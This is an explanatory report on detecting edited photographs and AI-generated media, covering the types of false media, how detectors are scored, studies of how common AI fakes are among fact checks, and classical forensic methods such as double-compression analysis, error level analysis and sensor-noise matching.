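# Detecting Edited Images and Machine-Written Text: What Forensic Methods Catch and What They Miss

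## The kinds of false media and the terms used to score detectors

Media forensics is the examination of photographs, video, sound and text for signs of how they were made. Its tools look for forensic traces, which are measurable irregularities that editing or generation leaves in a file, such as a patch of image noise that does not match its surroundings or a run of unusually predictable wording. A trace is a property of the file and does not depend on the meaning of its content. Fact-checkers and platform staff use these tools on doubtful posts, usually alongside slower work such as finding where a picture first appeared.

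Consider an invented post. It carries a photograph of a street under brown water, with the caption "Mill Street, Aldermere, yesterday afternoon". Aldermere is an invented town. The post could have come about in any of four ways:

- Someone photographed Mill Street yesterday and pasted in a boat from another picture.
- An image generator produced the whole picture from a written prompt.
- The photograph is real, and a language model wrote the caption, which may be right or wrong.
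- Nobody altered the photograph, but it shows another town six years ago.

Real disasters produce much the same mixture. A flash flood struck the border region of Nepal and China on 26 August 2026. The next day, the Australian news agency AAP published Nicholas's fact check, *Fake flood footage inundates social media after Nepal disaster*, which found the same generated before-and-after pictures of a ruined town on dozens of accounts. A Facebook video with more than 360,000 views actually showed a 2021 landslide in Atami, Japan, and a clip on X came from a 2025 mudslide in India. Another post used genuine video of the Nepal disaster but falsely claimed that HAARP, a research facility in Alaska, had caused it.

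### Edited, wholly generated and out-of-context media

An edited image is a photograph that someone has partly changed, by hand in a program such as Photoshop or with a generative tool. A wholly generated image comes entirely from a model. Out-of-context media, also called miscaptioned media, is authentic and unaltered, but the person posting it misstates who or what it shows, or where or when it was recorded. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) sorted more than 150,000 posts that X users had flagged as misleading into nearly the same three classes, and miscaptioned posts were the largest group.

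A face swap is an image or video in which a model has replaced one person's face with another's. No version of the flood post contains one. A Reddit user coined the word "deepfake" in late 2017, and it originally meant a face swap. Many writers now use it for any generated picture, video or voice, so a detector sold as a "deepfake detector" may not be built to check a picture of a flooded street.

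Researchers draw the line between edited and generated images in different places. *AMMEBA* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the media in about 136,000 fact checks, counts any image that a model generated in whole or in part as an AI image. That includes a real photo of a street with a boat added by a generative tool, as well as a fully generated street scene. In this report, the photo with the added boat counts as an edited image, whichever tool made the change, because most of the picture still comes from a camera and a forensic method can compare the changed region with the rest.

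Dufour and colleagues also count an alteration as a content manipulation only if it looks native to the scene and bears on the false claim, a condition that forensic tools do not apply. One of their examples is a flooded subway station with a shark added. The boat in the Mill Street picture bears on the claim if the caption says that residents can now leave only by boat, but not if it says only that the street flooded. The pixels and any traces of editing in them are the same under either caption.

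Their other main category is context manipulation, which they divide by what is wrong in the caption: the date, the location, the identity of a person or object, or the circumstances (for example, a celebration described as a riot). One claim can fall under several of these. The six-year-old photograph has the wrong date and location. A picture shared as the world's smallest bird had the wrong identity, because it showed a figurine of a chickadee.

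### How an item was made and whether its claim is true

These definitions mix two questions that need separate answers: where an item came from and whether the claim made in the post is true. Forensic methods address the item's origin, meaning whether a camera recorded it, someone changed it afterwards, or a model produced it. People who run these methods usually want to know whether the claim is true, and they can easily mistake a finding about origin for an answer to that question.

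Whether a photograph has been edited does not determine whether its caption is true. A resident might photograph Mill Street at dusk, then brighten the dark picture before posting it with an accurate caption. Software would have altered nearly every pixel. The six-year-old photograph of the other town has a false caption even though its pixels are unchanged.

Adjusting a photograph's brightness can also mislead viewers. In 1994 *Time* magazine darkened a police photograph of O. J. Simpson for its cover, which made him look more sinister. Technically, that is the same kind of adjustment as the resident's. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) expect that telling cosmetic alterations from editorial ones will be hard, as phones and editing software apply AI-based improvements to most pictures. A tool that measures the change in tone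 cannot tell them apart, because the difference lies in what the change leads a viewer to believe.

Honest reports can also use generated material. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview from the US standards institute, mentions BBC interviews in which the broadcaster used face swaps to protect people's anonymity and told the audience so. It warns against treating "synthetic" as a synonym for "deceptive". It also describes two kinds of label that platforms might attach, one about process ("AI-generated") and one about impact ("deceptive"), but a forensic score can support only the process label.

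The two questions coincide in one situation, when the claim is itself about origin. *MMMMM* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier classifications of misleading posts, one of which has a category for denial, in which someone dismisses an image as inauthentic. If a neighbour replies to a true picture of Mill Street with "this is AI", evidence about how the picture was made bears directly on whether the neighbour is right. The review also covers a category for pictures that slant the truth, where knowing the file's origin helps little.

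### What a detector takes in and gives out

Most detectors are single-medium detectors, which examine either an image without its caption or a text without its accompanying photograph. In 2024, NIST still listed the use of accompanying claims, such as a stated time of capture, among possible improvements to automated detectors.

A detector usually outputs a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means the item looks more like the fakes its developers had in mind. Developers often present the score as a probability, but NIST cautions that it may be miscalibrated, in which case a score of 0.9 does not mean that nine in ten items with that score are fake.

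Detection gives one answer for the whole image. Localisation marks which pixels someone altered, normally as a mask, a black-and-white map the size of the picture. For the pasted boat, a good detector returns a high score, and a good localiser returns a black frame with a white boat. The mask is more useful to a person checking the post, who can then ask whether the boat matters to the caption. It adds little for the generated street, since the whole frame would be white.

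*ForensicHub* (Du, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a field split into four largely separate specialities: face manipulation, edits to ordinary photographs, wholly generated images, and forged documents such as receipts. Of the twenty representative methods it lists, all five for faces give only a verdict on the whole image, and all four for documents give only a mask. The split is awkward in practice because someone looking at the Aldermere post does not know in advance which of the four kinds of tool to use.

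Researchers compare detectors on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of items whose origin is known, together with rules for scoring a detector's answers. ForensicHub brings together 23 such collections, which vary widely in size. COVERAGE holds 100 genuine and 100 edited images, while GenImage holds about 1.33 million genuine images and 1.35 million generated ones.

The contents of a test collection limit what a detector's results can show. One version of CASIA, a set of edited photographs, has 920 fakes and no genuine images, so on its own it cannot show how often a detector flags a genuine image as fake. DeepFakeDetection, a face-swap collection, has 91,800 fakes and 10,741 genuine items, so a program that called everything fake would be right 90 percent of the time. Plain accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, is therefore a poor guide when the two classes differ in size.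 NIST adds that test items should resemble what the detector will handle in use, with the same compression and resizing, and should include the output of generators that the detector did not train on.

### Detection rate, false positives and AUC

Suppose a checker runs an image detector on 1,000 pictures from posts about a flood. The checker doesn't know that 100 are fake, meaning edited or wholly generated, and 900 are genuine. Old photographs with false captions count as genuine because the labels describe only how a picture was made. These numbers are invented.

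| | Pictures | Flagged at threshold 0.5 | Flagged at threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Genuine | 900 | 45 | 9 |
| All | 1,000 | 125 | 69 |

The base rate is the share of fakes among all the items tested, here 100 in 1,000, or 10 percent. The threshold, which someone has to choose, is the lowest score at which the checker flags a picture. Du and colleagues use 0.5 throughout to keep their comparisons fair, but that isn't necessarily the right setting for a newsroom.

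The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of fakes that the detector flags at a given threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags 80 of 100 fakes, or 80 percent. The false positive rate is the share of genuine items that it wrongly flags, which is 45 of 900, or 5 percent, at the same threshold. Each rate is calculated from a single row of the table, so neither depends on the proportion of fakes. The share of flags that are correct, here 80 of 125, falls as fakes become rarer.

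Raising the threshold to 0.9 cuts the false positive rate to 1 percent and the detection rate to 60 percent. Any detector whose scores for genuine and fake items overlap has this tradeoff, so a detection rate quoted without its false positive rate is almost meaningless. When a false accusation would do serious harm, some researchers first fix the false positive rate, for instance at 0.01 percent (one genuine item in 10,000), and then report the detection rate at that rate of false positives. NIST gives the example of students whose schools wrongly accused them of cheating because of text detectors.

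AUC avoids the choice of threshold. Take one fake and one genuine picture at random and compare their scores: the AUC is the chance that the fake has the higher score. In symbols, with *s* for the score and ties counted as half,

AUC = P(*s*(fake) > *s*(genuine)).

The 1,000 flood pictures contain 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.9 would mean that the fake scores higher in 81,000 of them. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies across all its values.

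AUC is convenient for comparing detectors, but it can mislead. The average includes thresholds that nobody would use, so two detectors with equal AUCs can perform very differently at a false positive rate of 1 percent. An AUC also describes performance on only one collection. In tests by Du and colleagues, a detector called HiFiNet had an AUC of 1.00 on images from the same collection as its training data, but 0.67 on images from a generator called Wukong. Another detector, Synthbuster, had an AUC of 0.39 on the Wukong images. A value below 0.5 means that it tended to give genuine images higher scores than generated ones.

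### Marks that makers add on purpose

A watermark showed that the pictures of the Nepal flood were generated. *Fact Check* (2026) reports that Lead Stories, a fact-checking site, uploaded the before-and-after composite to OpenAI's Verify tool, then each half separately, and that the tool found a SynthID watermark all three times. Such a watermark is a pattern that the generator adds to the pixels, too faint for people to see but readable by a matching decoder. Lead Stories also compared the pictures with street-level imagery of Trishuli Bazaar, the town that one post had named, and found that the terrain did not match.

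The other common mark is signed metadata, a signed record of a file's origin and edits. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) discusses standards that attach this record to the file. Tampering with the record invalidates the signature. Forensic specialists call methods that rely on such marks "active" and methods that examine a file without assuming any mark "passive".

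The forensic methods in the following sections are passive, so they can be used when media carry no mark. Young and colleagues expect that malicious content from open-source models will carry no marks and that skilled attackers will be able to strip or undermine any others. Many platforms also remove at least some metadata on upload to protect privacy. At present, a missing mark is therefore weak evidence of anything.

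A valid mark also has limits. Young and colleagues write that validated provenance data "is not proof that the content is true". If the camera had signed the six-year-old photograph, the signature could still be valid under the Aldermere caption. A checker who opened the signed record would have caught the false caption from the date and place of capture, but only if the photographer had chosen to record them and no platform had since removed them.

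## Which kinds of false media are most common

Choosing a test for the Mill Street post is easier if we know which of its four possible histories is most likely. If most false flood pictures are old photographs of other places, a search for earlier copies should come before any analysis of the pixels. Several groups have counted the kinds of false media, always among items that a fact-checker or a platform's users had already challenged. In the counts that separate the kinds, out-of-context media is much more common than edited or generated media. AI-generated material was rare before 2023 and now makes up between an eighth and a third of the items, depending on the count.

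### Fact checks up to 2023

Dufour and colleagues stopped collecting data for AMMEBA in November 2023, so their survey is now mainly a historical record. They took 135,838 English-language fact checks from 166 websites that use ClaimReview, a standard markup that fact-checkers attach to their articles. Eighty-three raters first judged whether each claim relied on media, meaning that it would make no sense or be much less convincing without the picture, video or recording. About 80 percent of recent claims did. Images were the most common type of media until 2022, when video began to overtake them. By the end of the survey period, video appeared in more than 60 percent of the claims that relied on media.

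The raters classified only the images in detail. Context manipulations were the largest class at every point with enough data. Images that carried the false claim as written text came second, and content manipulations, which include edited and AI-generated images, came last. This order matches the effort involved, since writing a false caption requires no image software.

This context class is slightly wider than out-of-context media. If someone makes a joke picture in Photoshop and another person reposts it as real, Dufour and colleagues count it as a context manipulation, because the repost misleads people by hiding that the picture was a joke. A forensic tool could still find traces of editing in that picture.

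In most of the context manipulations, the false caption was written across the image. For example, the old flood photograph might have "Mill Street, yesterday" in white letters along the top. The pixels have been changed openly, and a localiser could correctly mark the lettering without helping the checker learn anything about the flood. Text appeared in about 80 percent of all the images. Screenshots, collages and other composites also outnumbered plain photographs, which is a problem for forensic methods because taking a screenshot can recompress or resize the original picture.

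AI-generated images made up a tiny part of content manipulations until early 2023, but by November they were nearly as common as ordinary photo edits. Part of that rise may be due to greater attention from fact-checkers, who may have picked out AI images because they were new. Dufour and colleagues tracked the average number of fact checks per image, which they called the "Hype Index". For AI images, it rose sharply around the time of the viral picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket, then fell back to about the level for other edits. Repeated checks of the pope picture did not inflate the proportions, because the researchers counted each image once.

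Another bias had the opposite effect and lowered the count of AI-generated images. The raters had to take the fact check as the sole source of truth, so they recorded an image as AI-generated only if the fact-checker had said it was. Dufour and colleagues noticed several images with the hallmarks of AI generation whose fact checks did not mention it.

### Misleading posts on X up to January 2026

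Chrysidis and colleagues drew on Community Notes, a system in which X users write notes on posts they consider misleading and other users rate the notes. X shows a note under the post only if enough raters from different political camps agree that it is helpful. The researchers started with 1.8 million notes written between January 2021 and January 2026, kept those with words such as "photo" or "footage", and downloaded the posts that were still online. Their dataset, CONVEX, contains 66,135 note-post pairs for images and 86,131 for videos. A post with two notes can appear twice.

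Two automatic methods sorted the pairs. One searched the note for key phrases, such as "reused photo" for miscaptioned media or "photoshopped" for edited media. The other used Gemma 3, a Google model that accepts pictures and text, to classify each pair based on the post, its media and the note. When the two labels differed, the researchers ran Gemma again with the keyword label as a hint and took the majority of the three labels. The third label was therefore not independent of the keyword label.

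The table gives the resulting shares and three measures of how people responded to the posts. A few ambiguous pairs fall outside the three categories.

| Kind | Share of pairs | Virality share | Median hours to first note | Posts with a note that reached agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, miscaptioned | 60.2% | 0.91 | 9.4 | 28.4% |
| Images, edited | 23.3% | 1.02 | 8.5 | 30.4% |
| Images, AI-generated | 16.3% | 1.56 | 11.7 | 30.5% |
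| Videos, miscaptioned | 75.6% | 0.97 | 9.1 | 29.5% |
| Videos, edited | 9.3% | 1.13 | 9.8 | 29.9% |
| Videos, AI-generated | 12.8% | 1.25 | 11.3 | 36.2% |

To check the labels, the researchers examined 600 pairs by hand, 100 from each row of the table. For images, they agreed with 92 percent of the miscaptioned labels, 95 percent of the edited ones and 91 percent of the AI-generated ones. For videos, the figures were 91, 88 and 87 percent. Errors of this size would not change the ranking. Eight percent of the images labelled miscaptioned is about 3,200 images, and even if all of them were really AI-generated, the AI share would rise only from 16 to about 21 percent.

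The notes are a bigger source of doubt. Seven in ten posts never received a note that raters agreed on, so many of the labels rest on one volunteer's opinion. Some note-writers cite a chatbot's assessment of the picture as evidence, and Chrysidis and colleagues found in separate tests that such models are often wrong about images.

The shares also combine five years of data, so the 16.3 percent figure probably understates the AI share in recent posts. The number of images labelled AI-generated rose from 1,524 in 2023 to 3,822 in 2024 and 5,520 in 2025, while the monthly volume of edited media stayed fairly stable. Peaks in AI-generated media often coincided with the release of new tools, such as the free version of GPT-4o's image generator in April 2025 and, for video, Sora 2 and Veo 3.1. Miscaptioned media still remained the largest category for both images and videos.

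### How false posts spread and how users respond

The virality share in the table shows whether a kind of media turns up more often among the most popular posts than among all the posts in the dataset. Chrysidis and colleagues added up each post's reposts, likes and replies, and called it viral if the total put it in the top 1 percent for that month. For each kind of media,

virality share = P(kind | viral) / P(kind).

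A value of 1 means that the kind is as common among viral posts as elsewhere. AI-generated images averaged 1.56. Multiplying their overall share of 16.3 percent by that value suggests that they made up roughly a quarter of viral image posts. Miscaptioned images, at 0.91, would still account for more than half. These estimates are rough because the researchers averaged over months and the top 1 percent of a month's posts is a small group.

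Chrysidis and colleagues also compared active engagement (reposts and replies) with passive engagement (likes). Miscaptioned posts drew relatively more reposts and replies, while AI-generated posts drew relatively more likes. The researchers take this as a sign that miscaptioned posts provoke discussion, but reposts and replies both raise their index, so it cannot distinguish arguments in the replies from plain sharing.

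AI-generated posts took longer to receive their first note, with a median of more than 11 hours for both images and videos. Once a note had appeared, raters were more likely to agree on AI-generated videos than on other videos, and agreement took fewer notes, an average of 1.26 compared with about 1.4. For images, the advantage over edited media was negligible. Chrysidis and colleagues describe this as reaching consensus more quickly, but they measured the number of notes needed, not the hours. They suggest that visible flaws and citations of detection tools make AI-generated media easier to agree on, but they did not test this explanation.

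### Counts by fact-checkers in 2025 and 2026

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) coordinates a network of fact-checking organisations. In September 2026, 35 of them in the EU and Norway published 1,525 fact-checking articles, according to EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026). Of these, 235 (15 percent) dealt with content created or manipulated with AI. Examples included a fabricated crowd of Indians arriving at Zagreb Airport and a picture of the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, wearing a Palestinian flag at the United Nations. AI-generated content about the floods in Nepal and Tibet was among the month's five most widely circulated false stories.

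The AI share dropped in August and returned to its June level in September. A migration crisis in Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast, dominated the news in August, and about 22 percent of the network's articles that month concerned immigration. The AI share may well rise or fall with each month's news.

The share is higher at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) found that AI-generated false content made up 24 percent of the fact checks the charity published between January 2025 and March 2026, which Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports as "nearly a quarter". If the study had been done a year earlier, it would have found 8 percent. Full Fact's annual report (2026) also shows an increase, from four fact checks involving suspected AI in November 2024 to at least 27 in October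 2025.

The 24 percent figure includes items in which AI use was only suspected. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues examined 112 published items that mentioned a possible role for AI. Fact-checkers asserted AI's involvement without reservation in only 33 of them and used "almost certainly" or similar wording in another 13. If these 112 items are the ones behind the 24 percent, as they appear to be, counting only the 33 would lower the share to about 7 percent.

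Full Fact's count could easily have missed well-made fakes with no watermark or visible glitch, because of the evidence it relied on. Glitches, such as a soldier with three hands, contributed to the verdict in 68 of the 112 cases. Details that contradicted verified facts contributed in 63, and a lack of corroborating reports in 60. Watermarks, which the researchers regard as the strongest evidence, were present in 36.

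Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues then asked how many of the items could do harm. Their method puts three questions to the evidence:

- Does the claim give a substantially false understanding, or is it only narrowly inaccurate?
- Do enough people believe it to bring about a particular consequence?
- Could those who believe it act on it, and might they want to?

By this test, 46 of the 112 items (41 percent) had a substantive potential for harm, such as unrest, financial loss to scams or damage to health. The most common reason the other 66 had little or none was that too few people believed the claim (24 cases). In 19 the topic was inconsequential, and in 17 the claim was only narrowly inaccurate. The researchers acknowledge an outside review which found that such judgements about potential effects could be inconsistent. The result is still a useful check on the headline share, because a harmless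 joke and a scam count equally in a tally of AI fakes.

### Why the shares differ

ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) gives an even higher figure. The website collects fact checks from around the world and classifies them itself, so its figure deserves less weight, but it shows how much the counts can differ.

| Count | What it covers | Period | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
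| Chrysidis and colleagues, images | Notes on misleading image posts on X | January 2021 to January 2026 | 16.3% |
| Chrysidis and colleagues, videos | Notes on misleading video posts on X | January 2021 to January 2026 | 12.8% |
| EDMO | All articles by 35 fact-checking organisations | September 2026 | 15% |
| Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues | All fact checks by Full Fact | January 2025 to March 2026 | 24% |
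| ImageWhisperer | 2,189 claims from fact-checkers worldwide | 1 January to 21 April 2026 | 31% |

Much of the disagreement comes from different denominators. Chrysidis and colleagues divide by posts with pictures or video, whereas EDMO divides by all fact-checking articles, including those about a false statistic or a misquoted politician. If 80 percent of EDMO's articles concerned media, the proportion that Dufour and colleagues found in their survey, the 235 AI cases would be 19 percent of the media cases instead of 15 percent of all articles.

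The sources also differ in what they count as AI media. Chrysidis and colleagues count edited media separately from AI-generated media, while EDMO and Full Fact include real footage altered with AI. Full Fact also includes cases where the use of AI was only a possibility.

Fact-checkers do not pick claims at random either. Full Fact favours claims that are widely shared, concern a matter of public debate or could hurt people, along with some that make good teaching examples. It also checks posts that Facebook and Instagram users have flagged, and it often drops investigations that reach no conclusion. As a British charity that follows national politics, it will therefore see a different mix from a network spread across Europe. In the British study, 58 of the 112 AI items misrepresented the actions or views of prominent politicians. On X, volunteers choose which posts to write notes on, and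 Chrysidis and colleagues cite an estimate that a tenth of them write about 58 percent of the notes.

Some material disappears before anyone can count it. CONVEX leaves out deleted posts and suspended accounts. Dufour and colleagues found that links to false posts broke fastest soon after a fact check appeared, and they expect more harmful posts to disappear more often. False media that circulates in private messages, or that nobody thinks to question, may never enter any of these counts. To measure how common each kind of false media is online, researchers would have to check every item in a random sample of everything people post, which none of these groups attempted.

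For the same reason, a checker cannot use any of these shares as a base rate. Each is a share of items already judged false or misleading, whereas the doubtful posts that reach a newsroom include true ones. In CONVEX, edited and AI-generated images together make up about 40 percent of the image pairs. If half of the pictures a checker received were unaltered and came from accurate posts, and the rest resembled CONVEX, only about 20 percent of all the pictures would be edited or generated. Another 30 percent would be miscaptioned, and most of those would contain no trace for an image detector to find.

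## Finding edits from compression, noise and duplicated regions

The oldest forensic methods look for edits like the boat pasted into the Mill Street photograph. They rely on the traces left by the steps a camera takes to produce a digital photograph. Light reaches the sensor through a mosaic of red, green and blue filters, so each pixel records only one colour. Software fills in the other two, adjusts colour and exposure, compresses the result into a JPEG file and attaches notes about the camera. Nikoukhah lists the traces of these steps in a presentation on image forensics. The boat came from a different picture, so its traces may not match those of the street around it.

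An examiner normally begins with the quickest checks and leaves those that need the most judgement until last. *Detecting Digital Image Forgeries Using Sensor Pattern Noise* (Lukáš, Fridrich and Goljan, 2006) recommended running several tests and weighing their results together, because no single test works on every edit. We assume for now that the person who posted the Mill Street picture sent the checker the original file, not a copy downloaded from a social network.

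### Metadata

A camera normally records its model, the exposure settings, and the date and time in the file's metadata, and a phone may add the location. Editing programs often change this metadata or add their own name to it. If the Mill Street file contains yesterday's date and the model of the poster's phone, that fits the caption. But this is weak evidence, because anyone can rewrite ordinary metadata with free software, and it has no digital signature that would reveal the change.

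It is just as easy to read too much into signs of editing software. FotoForensics is a website where anyone can run several of these tests on a picture. Its *Tutorial* on common analysis mistakes warns against treating "Photoshop" in the metadata as proof of deceit, since people also use Photoshop to prepare pictures for the web. The resident who brightened a dark photograph of the street could leave the same word in the file.

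The tutorial suggests testing the narrower claim that the file is exactly as the camera saved it. A single sign of a later save disproves this, although it doesn't show that anyone changed the content. The compression settings stored in every JPEG can reveal a later save. Krawetz (2007), in a paper for the Black Hat security conference, treats these settings as a fingerprint. If a phone model always uses one set and the file contains another, some other program has saved the picture since.

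### Double compression

JPEG compression divides a picture into squares of 8 × 8 pixels. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) converts the 64 pixel values in each square into 64 coefficients, which measure how strongly particular patterns, from broad shading to fine ripples, are present. The compressor then divides each coefficient by a number called the quantisation step and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. Larger steps give smaller files and lower quality. Rounding permanently loses information and leaves a pattern that an edit disturbs.

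Suppose the phone used a step of 7 for one of the 64 patterns. On opening the file, an editing program can recover only multiples of 7 for that coefficient. The editor pastes in the boat and saves the picture with a step of 5, so the program divides those multiples by 5 and rounds again:

| Value after the first save | 0 | 7 | 14 | 21 | 28 | 35 | 42 | 49 | 56 | 63 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
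| Divided by 5 | 0 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5.6 | 7 | 8.4 | 9.8 | 11.2 | 12.6 | 14 |
| Rounded (the "bin") | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

Bins 2, 5, 9 and 12 stay empty. Bin 2, for example, collects values between 7.5 and 12.5, and no multiple of 7 lies in that range. The pattern repeats every seven bins, so bins 16 and 19 are empty too.

The boat's coefficients fill these gaps because the boat never went through the first save. In an untouched part of the street, a coefficient that was 11 before any compression became 14 in the first save, and the second save put it in bin 3. In the boat, the second save divides 11 by 5 to get 2.2, which goes in bin 2.

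Lin, He and colleagues (2009), in *Fast, automatic and fine-grained tampered JPEG image detection via DCT coefficient analysis*, give the general rule. With a first step *q*₁ and a second step *q*₂, a coefficient *u* ends up in

bin = round( round(*u* / *q*₁) × *q*₁ / *q*₂ ),

and the pattern repeats every *q*₁ / gcd(*q*₁, *q*₂) bins, where gcd is the greatest common divisor. If the second step is larger than the first, no bins need be empty, but some are fuller than others. With a step of 5 followed by 7, bin 1 collects two multiples of 5 (5 and 10) while bin 2 collects only one (15).

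The boat will usually lack the pattern even if it came from another JPEG, because its old 8 × 8 grid would have to line up with the street's grid, and a boat placed at random has only a 1 in 64 chance of lining up. Squares along the boat's edge also mix pixels from both pictures.

Double compression in a file is therefore not suspicious in itself, because opening a photograph and saving it again produces it. Lin and colleagues criticise earlier work, including Popescu and Farid's *Statistical tools for digital forensics* (2004), for treating images with the double-compression pattern as possible forgeries. Their own method treats the regions without the pattern as suspicious.

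Their program counts how many squares fall in each bin and finds the period of the pattern, *p*. A pasted square should land in any of the *p* bins with about equal probability, while an untouched square will favour the full ones. If a bin holds a share *h* of all the squares in its period, then

P(pasted) = (1/*p*) / (1/*p* + *h*).

With a period of 7, a square has an 88 percent probability of belonging to the pasted boat if its bin holds 2 percent of the total, and a 42 percent probability if its bin holds 20 percent. The formula assumes that pasted and untouched squares are equally common, so it overstates the probability when the boat is small. One coefficient is weak evidence, but a colour JPEG has up to 192 sets of bins (64 patterns in each of three colour channels), and the program adds up the evidence from those that show a period. A cluster of squares with high totals marks the suspected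 edit.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 images made by students, half of them edited, with first and second saves at JPEG qualities from 50 to 95. Average detection rates were only about 60 percent. When both saves used the same quality, the method did no better than guessing whether an image had been edited, because rounding to multiples of 7 a second time changes nothing. Boato and Pèrez-Gonzàlez (2016) describe nearly identical qualities, and any quality of 90 or above, as the challenging cases. The method also fails if the street photograph was not a JPEG before the edit.

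The final file records the step of 5 but not the earlier step of 7, so an analyst has to estimate the earlier one. Lukáš and Fridrich (2003), in *Estimation of primary quantization matrix in double compressed JPEG images*, tried three ways of doing this, and a small neural network worked best. According to *Primary quantization matrix estimation of double compressed JPEG images via CNN* (2019), methods that rely on an explicit statistical model work only for certain combinations of compression qualities and grid positions.

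### Error level analysis

Error level analysis (ELA), which Krawetz covered in the same 2007 paper, is a cruder way to look for differences in compression, and its results are easy to misread. A program resaves the suspect picture as a JPEG of known quality and subtracts the new version from the old one. It then displays the difference as an image, bright where the pixels changed a lot and dark where they changed little.

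To see why a pasted region can stand out, suppose the phone saved the street in steps of 6 and the editor saved the finished picture in steps of 2. The street's coefficients are still multiples of 6, while the boat's may be any multiple of 2. If the ELA program now saves the picture in steps of 3, the street's values stay the same, but boat values of 2, 4 and 8 become 3, 3 and 9. These changes make the boat look brighter than the street.

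Brightness also depends on what the picture shows. FotoForensics' *Tutorial* on error level analysis explains that high-contrast edges normally look brighter than flat surfaces such as a clear sky. A white hull against brown water would stand out even if the boat was in the original photo. The checker should compare the hull's outline with other hard edges, such as window frames, and its flat side with other flat surfaces.

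The tutorial lists several more causes of misleading results:

- Adobe programs can sharpen edges automatically on saving, which makes them brighter.
- A boat taken from a low-quality picture may look darker than its surroundings, not brighter.
- Automatic colour correction on iPhones and some Android phones since 2020 can produce red and blue patches that used to suggest Photoshop.
- After many saves, further saving changes nothing, and the result is black everywhere.

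Advice for journalists can make the method sound simpler than it is. The European Broadcasting Union's guide *Unmasking image manipulation with EXIF data & ELA* recommends uploading the picture to an ELA tool and says the error level should be "quite even and bright" throughout. By that standard, an unedited photograph of a row of houses under a clear sky could look edited.

A 2013 dispute showed how badly the method can go wrong. Krawetz analysed Paul Hansen's prize-winning photograph from Gaza and concluded that it was probably a composite of several pictures. World Press Photo, which awarded the prize, asked outside experts to examine the photograph. JTA's *Press photo group stands by accused Gaza photographer* (2013) reports that Hany Farid and Kevin Connor compared the camera's raw file with the published JPEG and found retouched colour and tone but no significant evidence of compositing.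 British Journal of Photography's *World Press Photo controversy* quotes another expert, Eduard de Kam, who found every pixel in the same position in both files.

Farid and Connor, quoted in The Independent, said ELA "frequently misidentifies authentic photos as altered" and also misses altered ones. They gave no error rates in that statement, but the Hansen case supports the first claim. An uneven ELA picture is a reason to look more closely at a region, but it shouldn't count as a finding on its own.

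### Sensor noise

Tiny flaws in the silicon make some of a sensor's pixels slightly more sensitive to light than others, which leaves the same pattern in every photograph the sensor takes. *Digital image forensics*, a tutorial, compares this pattern to an unintentional watermark. An object pasted in from another camera's photograph lacks the pattern. If the object came from the same camera but was moved to a different position in the frame, its pattern doesn't match the pixels around it.

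Lukáš and colleagues describe the raw signal *y* at a pixel as

*y* = *f* · (*x* + *s*) + *c* + *r*,

where *x* is the light from the scene, *s* is random variation in that light, *c* is a small signal present even in darkness, and *r* is other random noise. The factor *f* is close to 1 and differs from pixel to pixel. It is the useful part, since it stays fixed over time while the random terms change with every shot.

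To estimate the pattern, the examiner applies a noise-removing filter to many photographs from the same camera and subtracts each filtered photograph from its original. The differences are mostly noise, and averaging them cancels the random part and leaves the fixed pattern. Lukáš and colleagues used 300 photographs and recommend more than 50.

The examiner then extracts the noise *n* from the suspect region in the same way and compares it with the reference pattern *P* for that part of the sensor. The measure is the ordinary correlation coefficient,

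ρ = (*n* − mean *n*) · (*P* − mean *P*) / ( ‖*n* − mean *n*‖ ‖*P* − mean *P*‖ ),

which is near 0 for unrelated noise and higher where the pattern is present.

To learn what correlations arise by chance, Lukáš and colleagues took 9,000 regions of the same shape as the suspect region from 90 photographs by nine cameras. From these they calculated a p-value, the probability that a region without the right pattern would match it at least as well as the suspect region did. They treated the suspect region as pasted if the p-value was above 0.001. This reverses the usual reading of a p-value, because a high value here means the region matches the pattern no better than one from the wrong camera.

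The test identified all six of the researchers' forgeries, even after JPEG compression at quality 70. One forgery was a duck copied within the same photograph. A person pasted from another camera's picture gave the narrowest margin, with a p-value of 0.0048 at quality 70. In a separate trial, a program searched 81 unaltered photographs for suspicious regions. The researchers set aside 17 photographs in which the chosen region was completely black or white, and the test wrongly flagged 2 of the other 64 as forged. In both, the chosen region had a complicated texture and was partly overexposed.

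The equation explains the errors in dark and overexposed regions. With almost no light, there is little signal for *f* to multiply, and an overexposed pixel gives the same maximum value whatever its sensitivity. Fine texture causes errors because the filter mistakes some of it for noise. A black tarpaulin in the flood picture, or sunlight glaring off the water, might therefore look pasted. The examiner should check whether other regions of similar brightness and texture pass the test.

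In earlier work on identifying cameras, Lukáš, Fridrich and Goljan matched several thousand images to the right one of nine cameras without an error, and they report that the method remained reliable after compression or resizing. Identifying a camera is easier than checking the boat because the examiner can use the whole frame instead of one small region. The main obstacle to checking the boat is probably getting dozens of other photographs from the poster's phone, which a cooperative witness might supply but an anonymous poster probably won't.

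### Duplicated and resized regions

People often hide something by covering it with a piece of the same picture, such as by copying floodwater over a dry doorstep. In copy-move detection, an examiner searches for these duplicates. This requires no knowledge of the camera, because two identical patches of rippling water are unlikely to occur naturally. The method would not find the boat, which came from another photograph, but it might reveal patches the editor copied to cover things around it.

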